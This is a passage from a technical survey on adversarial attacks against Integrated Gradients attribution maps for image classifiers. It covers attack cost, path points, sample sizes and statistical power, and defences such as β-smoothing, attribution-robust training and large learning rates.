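The computation is proportional to m, so the obvious way to reduce it is to use fewer path points. This seems to make the map itself only slightly worse. Singhi and Kumari measured IG's insertion score, which is higher if the class probability recovers quickly as pixels are revealed in order of their attribution. With Inception V3, the score was 0.135 for 128 points, 0.133 for 64 and 0.129 for 32. They conclude that using more than about 32 points brings only marginal gains. On this evidence, the first attack probably needed fewer than the 100 points it used.

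But an attacker also needs to know how the map changes with the image, and that can require more points than the map does. Second derivatives are concentrated where the path crosses a bend in the network, so a coarse sum can easily miss the bend or give it too much weight. The saturating network from earlier sections shows this, with the input (1.5, 0.5), a baseline of (0, 0) and softplus units with β = 10. The table gives the rate at which the first feature's IG score changes as the second feature increases:

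| Path points | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.94 |
| 3 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.32 |
| 10 | −0.38 |
| Exact value for the ReLU network | −0.375 |

With two points, one lands exactly on the bend and the estimate is 2.5 times too large. With three, the two points nearest the bend are too far from it, and the estimate is less than half the true value. The sign is correct with two or more points, so an attack that uses only the sign would still work here. In a deep network, each pixel's derivative sums contributions of different signs from many bends, so errors of this size could easily reverse the sign of the total.

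A coarse sum can also make an attack appear to succeed when it hasn't. A perturbation might push a bend past one of the few path points, which changes the coarse map a lot and the accurate map hardly at all. The attacker can avoid this error by searching with few points and checking the best candidates with many. For example, 300 steps with 10 path points take 6,000 gradients, and recomputing the ten best candidates with 100 points takes another 1,000. The total of 7,000 is about a ninth of the 60,000 for the full attack. How much weaker this would make the attack on a real network is an open question, but the reported success would be genuine.

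Sarkar and colleagues cut the number of path points to reduce computation, but only in the attack used during training. They went from 50 points to 5 for flowers and traffic signs, and to 10 for handwritten digits and clothing. With 7 steps, the training attack on a flower image takes 35 path-point evaluations, compared with 5,000 in the final test. They also left one term of their training loss out of this attack because it would have required a second IG map at every step.

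Their example supports coarse attacks less than it seems to, because the training attack's path runs from the original image to the perturbed one instead of starting at a black image. No pixel changes by more than 8 grey levels on that path, so with 5 points each step changes a pixel by at most 1.6 levels. On a path that starts at black, each step changes a bright pixel by about 5 levels even with 50 points.

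Attributions along the short path can differ from the change in the ordinary IG map, although Sarkar and colleagues treat the two as equal. Only their totals have to agree. Take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), and move the input from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The ordinary IG scores go from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), so each rises by 0.5. Along the short path only the second feature changes, so the attributions are (0, 1). An attack that maximises the short-path attributions may therefore miss the perturbations that would change the ordinary IG map most.

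### Attacking the gradient map and transferring the result

Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid the integration path by attacking the simple gradient and hoping that the image's IG map also changes. In their setting, this reduces the search from 2,500 path-point evaluations to 50. Checking the result requires computing IG maps before and after the attack, which adds 100 ordinary gradients.

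They tested the idea on 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, using the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues. Perturbations aimed only at the gradient map also changed the IG maps, and did so more than they changed the maps from two methods that average gradients over noisy copies of the image. In the example they show, with perturbations limited to 4 grey levels, the effect looks similar on the IG and gradient maps.

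Their explanation is that two nearby images can lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the network's output, as in the earlier example f = |x₁ − x₂|, so their gradients and paths both differ. They argue that this happens less often when the output surface is smooth, so a network with less curvature should better resist both transferred and direct attacks.

In their implementation, the "gradient map" is gradient times input. With a black baseline, this is IG with a single path point, so the transfer attack amounts to cutting m to 1. The toy networks from earlier sections suggest when the transfer attack will work. For f = x₂ + softplus_β(x₁ − x₂), the bend runs from the baseline to the input, and a perturbation that swaps the two gradients also swaps the two IG scores. In the saturating network, the bend is halfway along the path and the gradient at the input is zero, so the attacker gets no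 signal (first row of the table above), even though the IG map can change.

So the attacker can't use anything the network does far from the input, which may determine most of the IG map if the network is saturated. The experiment doesn't show how much the attacker loses in practice, because it only compares IG with other attribution methods under the same transferred perturbation. Measuring the loss would require attacking IG directly on the same images.

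In the same paper, direct attacks on IG with 50 steps each on ImageNet changed the direction of the map about 80% as much as direct attacks on gradient times input did, but took 50 times as much computation. A transferred attack presumably changes the IG map less than a direct one. It might still be a good starting point for a short direct attack, which could then correct for the parts of the path that the gradient misses.

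### One step without access to the weights

The one-step attack *eXIAA*, which Pesce and colleagues published in November 2025, removes both P and c from the formula. It faintly blends important pixels from an image of the runner-up class into the original. The attacker needs the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights. Apart from some predictions to find a suitable second image, the only substantial computation is that image's IG map, which takes 50 gradients with 50 path points. If the model runs as an online service, the service computes these gradients.

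For IG maps, the results depend heavily on the network. The table uses the faintest blend they tried, α = 0.03, and gives the total absolute change in the map as a share of the original total:

| Network | Share of positive features blended in | One-step attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 14% | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 41% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 72% | 58% |
| Vision transformer | 1% | 12% | 4% |
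| Vision transformer | 10% | 38% | 13% |
| Vision transformer | 80% | 70% | 29% |

On ResNet-18, the attack does no better than noise until it changes a fair number of pixels. A stronger blend doesn't help much either. With α = 0.15 and 10% of the features, the attack changes the map by 85%, while noise changes it by 80% and disturbs the prediction less. On the vision transformer, the attack has about two and a half to three times the effect of noise at α = 0.03.

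Choosing the runner-up class seems to matter. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, images from that class changed the maps at least as much as images from any other class. The method does nothing to preserve the label, but at α = 0.03 the model's confidence changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on average.

The attacker gives up control over the new map. Total absolute change can also overstate the attack's success, since doubling every score in a map counts as a 100% change even though the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Pesce and colleagues compare their method only with noise, so it is unclear how far it falls short of an iterative attack on the same images.

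An attacker could recover some strength by trying several versions of a photograph and keeping the best. The experiments used 3 source images, 5 values of α and 10 shares of features, or 150 versions of each photograph. Requesting an IG map for every version, with 50 path points each, would take 7,500 gradients, compared with 5,000 for the direct 50-step attack. The only remaining advantage would be that the attacker doesn't need the model's weights.

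## How cost limits the number of inputs tested

Attacking one IG map with the settings of Ghorbani and colleagues takes about seven minutes on the 2017 GPU from the previous section. Attacking all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 250 days on that GPU, even with only one attack, one perturbation limit and one network. Researchers therefore attack a sample, often of 100 to 1,000 images.

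The table lists the samples in some of the main studies, and its last column shows whether the researchers name cost or scale as the reason for their choice of sample or data. Two of the studies used attacks to test their own methods. In *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), Singh, Kumari and colleagues trained networks to have stable maps, then attacked the maps to see how well the training had worked. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), Wang and Kong proved limits on how far certain maps can change and used attacks to check those limits.

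| Study | Inputs attacked | Data and network | Attack steps | Cost named as the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 512 | ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 300 | No |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | 100 per attribution method | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 500 for IG | No |
| Singh and colleagues | 1,000 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 | No |
| Singh and colleagues | at most 136 | Flower photographs, WideResNet-28-10 | 100 | No |
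| Wang and colleagues, direct attacks | 1,000 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, transferred attack | 200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | No |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | 10,000, each 20 times | MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 200 | No |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | 10,000 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 200 | No |
| Wang and Kong, 2024 | none | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | Yes |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues, main tests | 500 per configuration | Imagenette, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer | 10 | No |
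| Mehrpanah and colleagues, changes during training | 500 | MNIST digits, three-layer network | 10 | Yes |

### What researchers say about cost

Both "yes" entries concern the choice of data or network. None of these researchers say they chose the number of images because of the computation required, even where the calculations make that plausible.

Wang and Kong say that they ran no attack on ImageNet because attribution attacks are "not scalable to large size images". Four years earlier, however, Wang and colleagues had attacked IG directly on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, also with a ResNet-50, so the claim seems too broad.

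The claim makes more sense for the maps that Wang and Kong were studying. These are averages over many randomly shifted copies of the image, and the attack uses 300 copies at every step. They don't give the number of path points, but with 50, one attack of 200 steps takes

200 × 300 × 50 = 3 million path-point evaluations

compared with 2,500 for the attack by Wang and colleagues. At the speed from the previous section, that is about 12 hours per photograph instead of 36 seconds. So attacks on ordinary IG do scale to ImageNet, and attacks on this averaged version mostly don't.

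Wang and Kong contrast this with their proved limit, which they say takes around 15 seconds to compute for an ImageNet photograph. That looks too low, because their default is 100,000 shifted copies, which would take 12 minutes at 138 gradients per second even with a single path point each. Their GPU was newer but probably not fifty times faster, so they may have used fewer copies for the timing.

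Mehrpanah and colleagues call the evaluation of attribution robustness "computationally expensive" because it often needs second derivatives. They don't give this as a reason for using 500 images, 10 attack steps or Imagenette, and they leave ImageNet to future work. They do cite computational constraints for one experiment, which tracks the stability of the maps throughout training at several learning rates. This experiment repeats the attack at many points in each training run, and it uses a three-layer network on handwritten digits.

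Computing time grows with the number of networks as well as the number of images. Their main comparison covers seven training methods and two architectures, or 14 configurations. If they used 50 path points for IG, 500 attacks of 10 steps would take about an hour per configuration on the 2017 GPU. With the 300 steps and 100 path points of the first attack, each configuration would take 60 hours, and all 14 would take five weeks. A stronger test would have taken that long, but this isn't evidence of why they chose the weaker one.

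Wang and colleagues also discuss computation without linking it to their sample sizes. They note that the simple gradient takes much less computation to attack than IG, but this doesn't explain why they tested the transfer on 200 images and the far more demanding direct attacks on 1,000.

Computation also doesn't seem to be the only constraint on the number of inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same 512 photographs for IG and the simple gradient. The simple gradient takes a hundredth of the path-point evaluations, so they could have attacked 51,200 simple gradient maps with the same computation. They may have limited every method to the number of images they could test with the slowest one, to keep the comparison fair, but they don't say so. Myana and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images in 2026, even though they tested random perturbations, which need no attack steps. Singh and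 colleagues had only 136 flower photographs in their test set.

### The 200,000 attacked images

Wang and Kong report testing 200,000 attacked images for each combination of settings, hundreds of times more than the other studies. This seems to contradict the claim that cost limits the number of inputs tested.

The inputs were handwritten digits from MNIST, which have 784 pixels, and the network was a small convolutional one. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 192 times as many inputs. One pass through a ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications, while a small digit classifier typically needs a few million or fewer. Evaluating one path point can therefore easily take a thousand times less computation for a digit than for a photograph, so counts of evaluations are only comparable between networks of similar size.

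The number of different inputs is also smaller than it looks, because Wang and Kong attacked each of 10,000 test digits 20 times. Repeated attacks on a digit make it less likely that they missed a damaging perturbation of that digit, but they say little about other digits. If the results of two attacks on the same digit have a correlation of r, then for estimating an average the 200,000 attacks are worth about

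200,000 / (1 + 19r)

independent ones. That is 19,000 for r = 0.5 and 10,000 for r = 1.

The CIFAR-10 experiment in the same paper is a better counterexample. Wang and Kong used a ResNet-18 and compared their proved limit with the result of an attack for each of 10,000 test images. They plotted the 200 images for which the attack came closest to the limit. Ten thousand images is a large sample for this field, and the experiment shows that researchers can attack a whole test set if the images are small.

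### What a small sample can show

One image is enough to show that an attribution method can be manipulated on a particular network. For example, a perturbation might make the attribution map highlight a cloud instead of a truck while the predicted label stays the same. But a hand-picked example doesn't show how often the attack would work.

A success rate needs a sample and a definition of success, such as a top-k intersection below 10%. Suppose that all n attacks in a random sample succeed. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is pⁿ. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p for which this chance is 2.5%:

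p = 0.025^(1/n)

For 100 successes out of 100, this gives a lower bound of 96.4%, and for 512 out of 512 it gives 99.3%. So when an attack nearly always works, testing more than 100 images hardly changes the conclusion. Estimates of intermediate success rates are less precise. If 90 of 100 attacks succeed, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%, and if 900 of 1,000 succeed, it runs from 88% to 92%.

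The same formula applies to failures, but the conclusion is weaker. If an attack on a defended network fails on all 100 images tested, it could still work on up to 3.6% of images. A different attack could work on every image, and testing the first attack on more images can't rule that out.

Comparing two networks usually takes the most images. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two networks has the more stable maps, measured by the average rank correlation before and after an attack. If σ is the standard deviation of the correlation across images and Δ is the difference between the two averages, the number of images needed for each network is about

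n = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of size Δ four times out of five. With σ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.03, n is about 700.

Attacking the same images on both networks reduces the number of images needed, because an image with an unusually fragile map on one network often has a fragile map on the other. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so about 350 images are enough when ρ = 0.5.

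For other sample sizes and σ = 0.2, the results are:

| Images | Lowest plausible success rate if every attack succeeds | Detectable difference, different images | Detectable difference, same images and ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96.4% | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| 200 | 98.2% | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 512 | 99.3% | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The number of images needed depends on the size of the effect. On CIFAR-10, Singh and colleagues found an average Kendall correlation of 0.92 for their training method and 0.72 for ordinary adversarial training. With a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, fewer than 20 images per network would be enough to detect a difference that large, and they used 1,000.

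On the flower photographs, the same two methods scored 0.849 and 0.841. Detecting that difference would take about 12,000 images per network, or 6,000 if both attacks used the same images, but the test set has only 136. The methods rank in the opposite order on top-k intersection, at 79.8% and 80.8%. The flower data therefore seem insufficient to distinguish them.

The value of 0.2 for σ is an assumption, and the real value can vary widely between attribution methods. Few papers publish it, but Mehrpanah and colleagues report standard deviations for their sensitivity score. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, the standard deviation was 0.05 for IG and 0.54 for the simple gradient. If both networks in a comparison had the same standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 44 images for IG and 5,100 for the simple gradient.

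The sample size probably mattered for one of their results. Training with an explicit penalty on curvature lowered the IG score of the ResNet-50 from 0.10 to 0.08, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10. With 500 images, this difference is four times its standard error. With 100 images, it would be 1.8 times and not significant at the 5% level.

In a large table of such tests, some differences can also look significant by chance. The researchers compared six training methods with the ordinary one, for six attribution methods and two architectures, which makes 72 comparisons. Even if none of the training methods had any effect, about three or four comparisons would look significant at the 5% level. Chance can't explain a table in which most of the differences are significant, but any single borderline entry is weak evidence.

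### More images or a stronger attack

Under a fixed budget, a larger sample means a weaker attack. With 3 million path-point evaluations, which take about 12 hours on the 2017 GPU, a researcher could choose either of these:

| Images | Attack steps | Path points | Evaluations per image | Standard error of the average, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 0.006 |

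Both are realistic. The first uses the attack settings of Ghorbani and colleagues and the sample size of Dombrowski and colleagues. The second is close to what Wang and colleagues did for each attack and perturbation limit.

The second option has a smaller standard error, but its weaker search makes the maps look more robust than they are. An attack searches for the worst perturbation, and whatever it finds is at most as bad as the true worst case. A weaker search finds less damaging perturbations. The resulting error goes in the same direction for every image, so averaging over more images doesn't remove it.

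To compare the two errors, suppose that over a very large number of images the long attack would reduce the average rank correlation to 0.30, and the short attack only to 0.35. With 1,000 images, the short attack would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.36, which is narrow but excludes 0.30. With 100 images, the long attack would give about 0.26 to 0.34, which is less precise but centred on the more accurate value, although a still longer attack might get below 0.30.

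Some loss of strength is worth accepting. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. For the short attack to have the smaller total error, its bias must be less than

√(0.020² − 0.006²) ≈ 0.019

So the larger sample is better if cutting the attack to a tenth of its length changes the average correlation by less than about 0.02. Otherwise, the smaller sample is better.

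There is little evidence about how large this bias is for attribution maps. For ordinary attacks on predictions, it can be tiny. Singh and colleagues attacked the predictions of their CIFAR-10 network with 40, 100 and 500 steps, and its accuracy under attack was 37.6%, 37.4% and 37.2%. They also tried an attack that uses no gradients, in case the network only seemed robust because its gradients were unhelpful to the attacker, and it did no better. They report no such checks for their attacks on maps, where they varied the perturbation limit but not the number of steps.

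Attacks on maps may not level off as quickly. The success rate of *JECA^2*, a related attack that also changes the prediction, rose by about four percentage points between 60 and 100 steps. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 85%, that is well over three standard errors.

The bias doesn't affect the ranking of two networks if it is the same for both. That may often be true, but a defence can make the search harder without making the worst case any better. Suppose a short attack lowers the correlation to 0.50 on network A and 0.45 on network B, and a long attack lowers it to 0.30 and 0.40. A researcher who used only the short attack would wrongly rank A as more robust, and attacking ten times as many images would make the researcher more confident in that ranking.

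With the same 3 million evaluations, a researcher can use a mixed design that runs the short attack on 500 images and the long one on 50 of those images. The average gap between the two attacks' scores on the 50 images estimates the short attack's bias, and adding it to the short attack's average over all 500 images corrects for that bias. If the two attacks' scores have a correlation of 0.9 across images, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.015, compared with 0.020 for the long attack on 100 images. If the correlation is only 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.028, and running the long attack on 100 images would have been better. Even when the mixed design improves precision only slightly, the researcher can use the 50 long attacks to check whether the short attack can be trusted.

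### Which inputs and networks get tested

The calculations above assume a random sample of the inputs that people care about. In practice, several choices narrow it.

Ghorbani and colleagues chose their 512 photographs only from those the network classified correctly. SqueezeNet classifies roughly 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so this excludes about two in five. The restriction makes sense for a first demonstration, because an odd map for a wrong prediction could reflect the network's mistake. But a doctor may need the explanation most when the prediction is wrong. Networks also tend to have lower confidence on images they misclassify, and it isn't obvious whether this makes the maps easier or harder to manipulate. Lower confidence leaves more room for the probabilities to shift, but it also makes the label more likely to change.

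Attacking only the images that each network classifies correctly can also distort comparisons between networks, because a more accurate network's sample includes some harder images that a less accurate network's sample leaves out. On CIFAR-10, for example, the networks of Singh and colleagues classified between 87% and 95% of test images correctly, depending on the training method. Using only the images that all the networks classify correctly solves this problem but makes the sample even easier.

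Small images are a more serious restriction. The calculations with second derivatives suggest that maps of large images should be easier to attack, and in the first paper's experiments they were. The results of Wang and colleagues are less tidy. They summarise each attack by an area under a curve over four perturbation limits, and dividing that area by the width of the curve gives an average top-k intersection. For the top-k attack on IG, the averages are:

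| Data | Image size | Network | Average top-k intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet-20 | 28% |
| Flower photographs | 64 × 64 | ResNet-20 | 46% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | ResNet-50 | 35% |

In each case k is about 2% of the pixels, so the rows are roughly comparable. By this measure, the smallest images had the least stable maps and the medium-sized images the most stable. The networks and subject matter also differ, so this doesn't disprove the theory about image size, but it does mean that nobody can predict the result for photographs from a result for small images.

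The number of networks often limits what a study can conclude more than the number of images does. Many of these studies attack one network per data set, so a thousand images give a precise result for that network but almost no information about how much networks differ. In the experiments of Mehrpanah and colleagues, the curvature penalty made IG slightly more stable on the ResNet-50 but slightly less stable on the vision transformer, where the score rose from 0.04 to 0.05. With 500 images, both differences are several times their standard errors, so a study of either architecture alone would have reached a confident conclusion that didn't hold for the other.

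Networks with the same architecture also differ, because training starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues found that the training method of Chen and colleagues was sensitive to these starting weights, so they reported its best result across all their attempts. That favors the competing method but overstates the result someone should expect from training one network. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five attempts is on average about 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean. A test over images can't detect this variation between networks, because it holds the network fixed. To show that a training method produces more stable maps, researchers need to train several networks per method, which multiplies the computation again.

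Wang and Kong's CIFAR-10 plot is selective in the opposite direction. It shows the 200 images that came closest to violating the proved limit. This suits their purpose because one violation would refute the proof, but it can make the limit look much tighter than it is for typical images.

### What a paper should report

Most of what a reader needs takes no extra computation:

- how many inputs the researchers drew, how many they excluded and why, and whether every network faced the same inputs
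- the number of attack steps, their size, the number of path points and restarts, and the perturbation limit
- the standard deviation across inputs, and an interval for each average or success rate
- how many separately trained networks each result covers, and how the researchers chose them
- the result for random noise of the same size
- the reason for the sample size, with the hardware and running time if the reason is cost

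Current papers report some of the items on this list. Ghorbani and colleagues give the full settings of their attack but plot their averages without stating the spread. Mehrpanah and colleagues give standard deviations, significance tests, step sizes and results for random perturbations. Wang and Kong give the number and size of their steps but not the number of path points, so readers can only guess their total computation for IG.

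The most useful addition would be the plot of attack strength against number of steps suggested in an earlier section. If the similarity between the maps is still falling at the last step, the average is only an upper limit on how similar the maps stay, however many images it includes. If the similarity has levelled off, longer runs of the same attack are unlikely to change the result much, though a different objective or starting point still might. Recomputing the IG maps at ten steps of a 300-step run, with 100 path points per map, takes 1,000 gradients per image, compared with about 60,000 for the attack itself.

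## Making attributions robust and checking that they are

Attribution maps are unstable mainly because gradients change quickly from one input to the next, so most defences try to slow that change. A user can smooth the explanation without changing the network, or a developer can train a network whose gradients change more slowly. Both approaches weaken the known attacks. Ruling out every attack is much harder, and one published guarantee meant to do so contains an error.

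### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which computes the map on a copy of the network where softplus with a small β, around 1, replaces every ReLU. The original network still makes the prediction. The bound in their curvature theorem shrinks in proportion to β, which motivates this choice.

β-smoothing is closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input. Take a single unit, f(x) = ReLU(w · x), where w has length 1. Its gradient is w if z = w · x is positive, and zero otherwise. Noise in the input shifts z by a random amount, so the average gradient is w times the probability that the shifted value is positive. If the shift follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β), that probability is

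1 / (1 + e^{−βz})

which is exactly the slope of softplus. One pass with β-smoothing therefore gives the result that SmoothGrad would reach with infinitely many copies. At z = 0.1 and z = −0.1 the ordinary slopes are 1 and 0. With β = 1 they are 0.52 and 0.48, so crossing the bend hardly matters any more.

This equivalence is exact only for one layer. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two kinds of map look similar.

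β-smoothing takes much less computation. A β-smoothed gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every copy, typically 10 to 50. For IG with 50 path points, that is 50 gradients against 500 to 2,500.

Lowering β also moved the maps of already manipulated images away from the attacker's target and back towards the original explanation. But the attacker had made those images to fool the unsmoothed map, and someone who knows about the defence would attack the smoothed map instead.

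The researchers tried this too, with 100 targeted attacks per method. For all six attribution methods, the attacked β-smoothed maps resembled their targets less than the attacked ordinary maps did. SmoothGrad was about as robust as β-smoothing.

The searches were not equally thorough, though:

| Map attacked | Ordinary map: steps, learning rate | β-smoothed map: steps, learning rate |
|---|---|---|
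| Simple gradient | 1,500, 0.001 | 500, 0.00025 |
| IG | 500, 0.005 | 200, 0.0025 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1,500, 0.0002 | 1,500, 0.0002 |

Some of the apparent robustness could come from the shorter search. I doubt that it explains everything.

The attacks on β-smoothed maps changed the images at least as visibly as the other attacks, so the search wasn't stuck near the starting point. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the smoothed map was harder to manipulate even when both searches used the same settings.

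It is less clear what a β-smoothed map explains. When Mehrpanah and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50's units with β = 1, its accuracy on ten classes fell to chance. A map of that smoothed network, however stable, would describe a function that can't tell the classes apart. The VGG-16 that Dombrowski and colleagues used may tolerate smoothing better.

Smoothing had more mixed results in a later test. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong averaged IG maps over randomly perturbed copies of CIFAR-10 images and attacked the average directly, using 300 copies. They did this for an ordinary network and three networks trained to be robust. One of the three was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that protects predictions, and the other two with methods that protect maps.

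| Training | Top-k intersection, IG | Top-k intersection, smoothed IG | Kendall's correlation, IG | Kendall's correlation, smoothed IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 53% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| TRADES | 68% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues | 71% | 67% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Wang and Kong's earlier method | 84% | 85% | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The choice of training mattered far more than smoothing, which helped the ordinary network but mostly made the trained ones slightly worse. One possible reason is that the trained networks had few small bends left to average out, while averaging over 300 copies gave the attacker a more reliable direction to move in.

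### Training against attacks on the map

Chen and colleagues published an early method for training networks to have stable IG maps, in 2019. It minimises the average over the training data of

ℓ(x) + λ · max_{x′} ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here ℓ is the usual loss, x′ is any image within the perturbation limit of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term. IG(x, x′) divides the change in the loss between x and x′ among the pixels, using the straight path between the two images.The second term adds up absolute values because attributions can cancel. Suppose moving from x to x′ gives one pixel an attribution of +5 and another −5. The loss is unchanged, but the second term is 10. If the method used the plain sum instead, completeness would reduce that sum to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), and with λ = 1 the whole objective would become

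max_{x′} ℓ(x′)

This is the ordinary adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues. It therefore gives some control over attributions but misses changes that cancel out. Chen and colleagues also prove that the two objectives coincide for one-layer networks with common losses. This fits the earlier finding that an attacker can't change such a network's attribution map without changing its output.

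Their second objective minimises the largest value of ℓ(x′) + μ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁, so during training the attacker tries to damage both the prediction and the attributions at once.

Each training update begins with an attack, which holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to search for an x′ that makes the inner term large. A gradient step then updates the weights with x′ fixed. With 7 attack steps and 5 path points, the attack alone takes about 70 gradient computations per image.

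The researchers then ran the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues on the trained networks. The table gives the average top-k intersection under attack, with k = 1,000 for flowers and 100 for the rest:

| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | First objective | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 46.6% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
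| Traffic signs | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | 8.12% | 55.87% | 64.68% | 66.33% |

Ordinary adversarial training accounts for about four-fifths of the gain on flowers, the most striking result, but only about a fifth of the gain on Fashion-MNIST, where the attribution term matters much more. Chen and colleagues describe their models as consistently better than adversarially trained ones. That holds for top-k intersection, but on Fashion-MNIST and flowers the first objective gave a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarial training.

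With the combined objective, accuracy on unaltered flower photographs fell from 86.76% to 82.35%. These percentages match 118 and 112 correct answers out of 136, a difference of six images. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.4%.

Chen and colleagues also report that training didn't minimise their objective very well. At the end of training on MNIST with the first objective, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. They suggest that the second derivatives may be numerically unstable in deep networks, or that the architectures may be unsuited to stable attributions. Training was more erratic with deeper networks. Their 2019 results may therefore fall well short of what the objective allows.

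### Recent work on adversarial training

Two papers from March 2026 return to adversarial training, but neither provides much evidence about attacks on attribution maps. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalise changes in Grad-CAM maps, which are coarse heatmaps taken from a late layer of the network. In their main experiments, they attack the model's predictions.

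*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds a small block to an early layer of the network during adversarial training. The block blurs the network's internal feature maps. In tests with random Gaussian noise, adversarial training made the attribution maps more stable, and the blur improved their stability further.

A second measure, relative output stability, got worse instead. It compares the change in the map with the change in the logits, and lower is better. For IG, adversarial training raised it from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 5.56 to 5.60 on Imagenette. With the blur, it was 8.56 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.57 on Imagenette.

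A ratio like this can get worse even when the map becomes more stable, because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. Bhusal and colleagues are right that stable predictions don't guarantee stable maps, but an explanation attack would test the maps' stability more directly.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on Imagenette from 96.3% to 70.8%, and adding the blur lowered it further to 66.6%. In a study, 65 graduate students still rated the blurred networks' simple gradient maps highest for both sufficiency and trust, although people's trust in a map is not evidence that the map is hard to manipulate.

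### Using a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues train normally, without the attack or the penalty, but raise the learning rate almost to the point where training diverges.

A one-parameter example shows why this limits curvature. If the loss is ½aθ², its curvature is a, and a gradient step with learning rate η gives

θ ← (1 − ηa)θ

This shrinks θ only if a is below 2/η. With a larger a, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Raising the learning rate η from 0.005 to 0.5, as the researchers did for their ResNet-50, lowers this limit from 400 to 4.

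The limit applies to curvature with respect to the weights, whereas attributions depend on the inputs. The two are related because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to a weight affects the network much as a small change to a pixel does. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results of this kind to show that a larger learning rate should also reduce the expected input curvature. Their argument assumes that training has nearly converged and that a certain ratio of activations to weights and derivatives doesn't fall as the learning rate rises, and they checked the second assumption on a three-layer digit classifier.

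Their sensitivity score, where lower is better, gives these results:

| Training | Imagenette, gradient | Imagenette, IG | CIFAR-10, gradient | CIFAR-10, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Softplus from the start | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

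The Imagenette network is a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18. Explicitly penalizing the length of the input gradient makes training about four times slower, but the large learning rate matches or beats the penalty on Imagenette.

For IG the advantage is smaller. The score halves on Imagenette and gets slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Training with softplus from the start also takes about as much compute as ordinary training, and it does at least as well as the large learning rate in every column. However, it is less accurate, at 75% on Imagenette compared with 83%.

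Using one large learning rate for a whole vision transformer makes training unstable, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier. On Imagenette, this lowered the gradient score from 0.11 to 0.07 and raised accuracy from 67% to 73%. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the gradient score barely improved, from 0.69 to 0.65, and the IG score rose from 0.39 to 0.47.

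The method also fails for many attention-based maps. A transformer computes attention weights that determine how much each image patch draws on the others, and some attribution methods use these weights as attributions. With the large learning rate, the score for the last layer's attention on Imagenette stayed at 0.14. The score for attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

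Softmax makes each patch's attention weights add up to 1. If the weights have to stay nearly equal, an attacker has little room to change them. The ordinary transformer's attention was almost uniform, so its maps were stable partly because they contained little information. The larger learning rate concentrated the attention, which made the maps more specific and easier to change.

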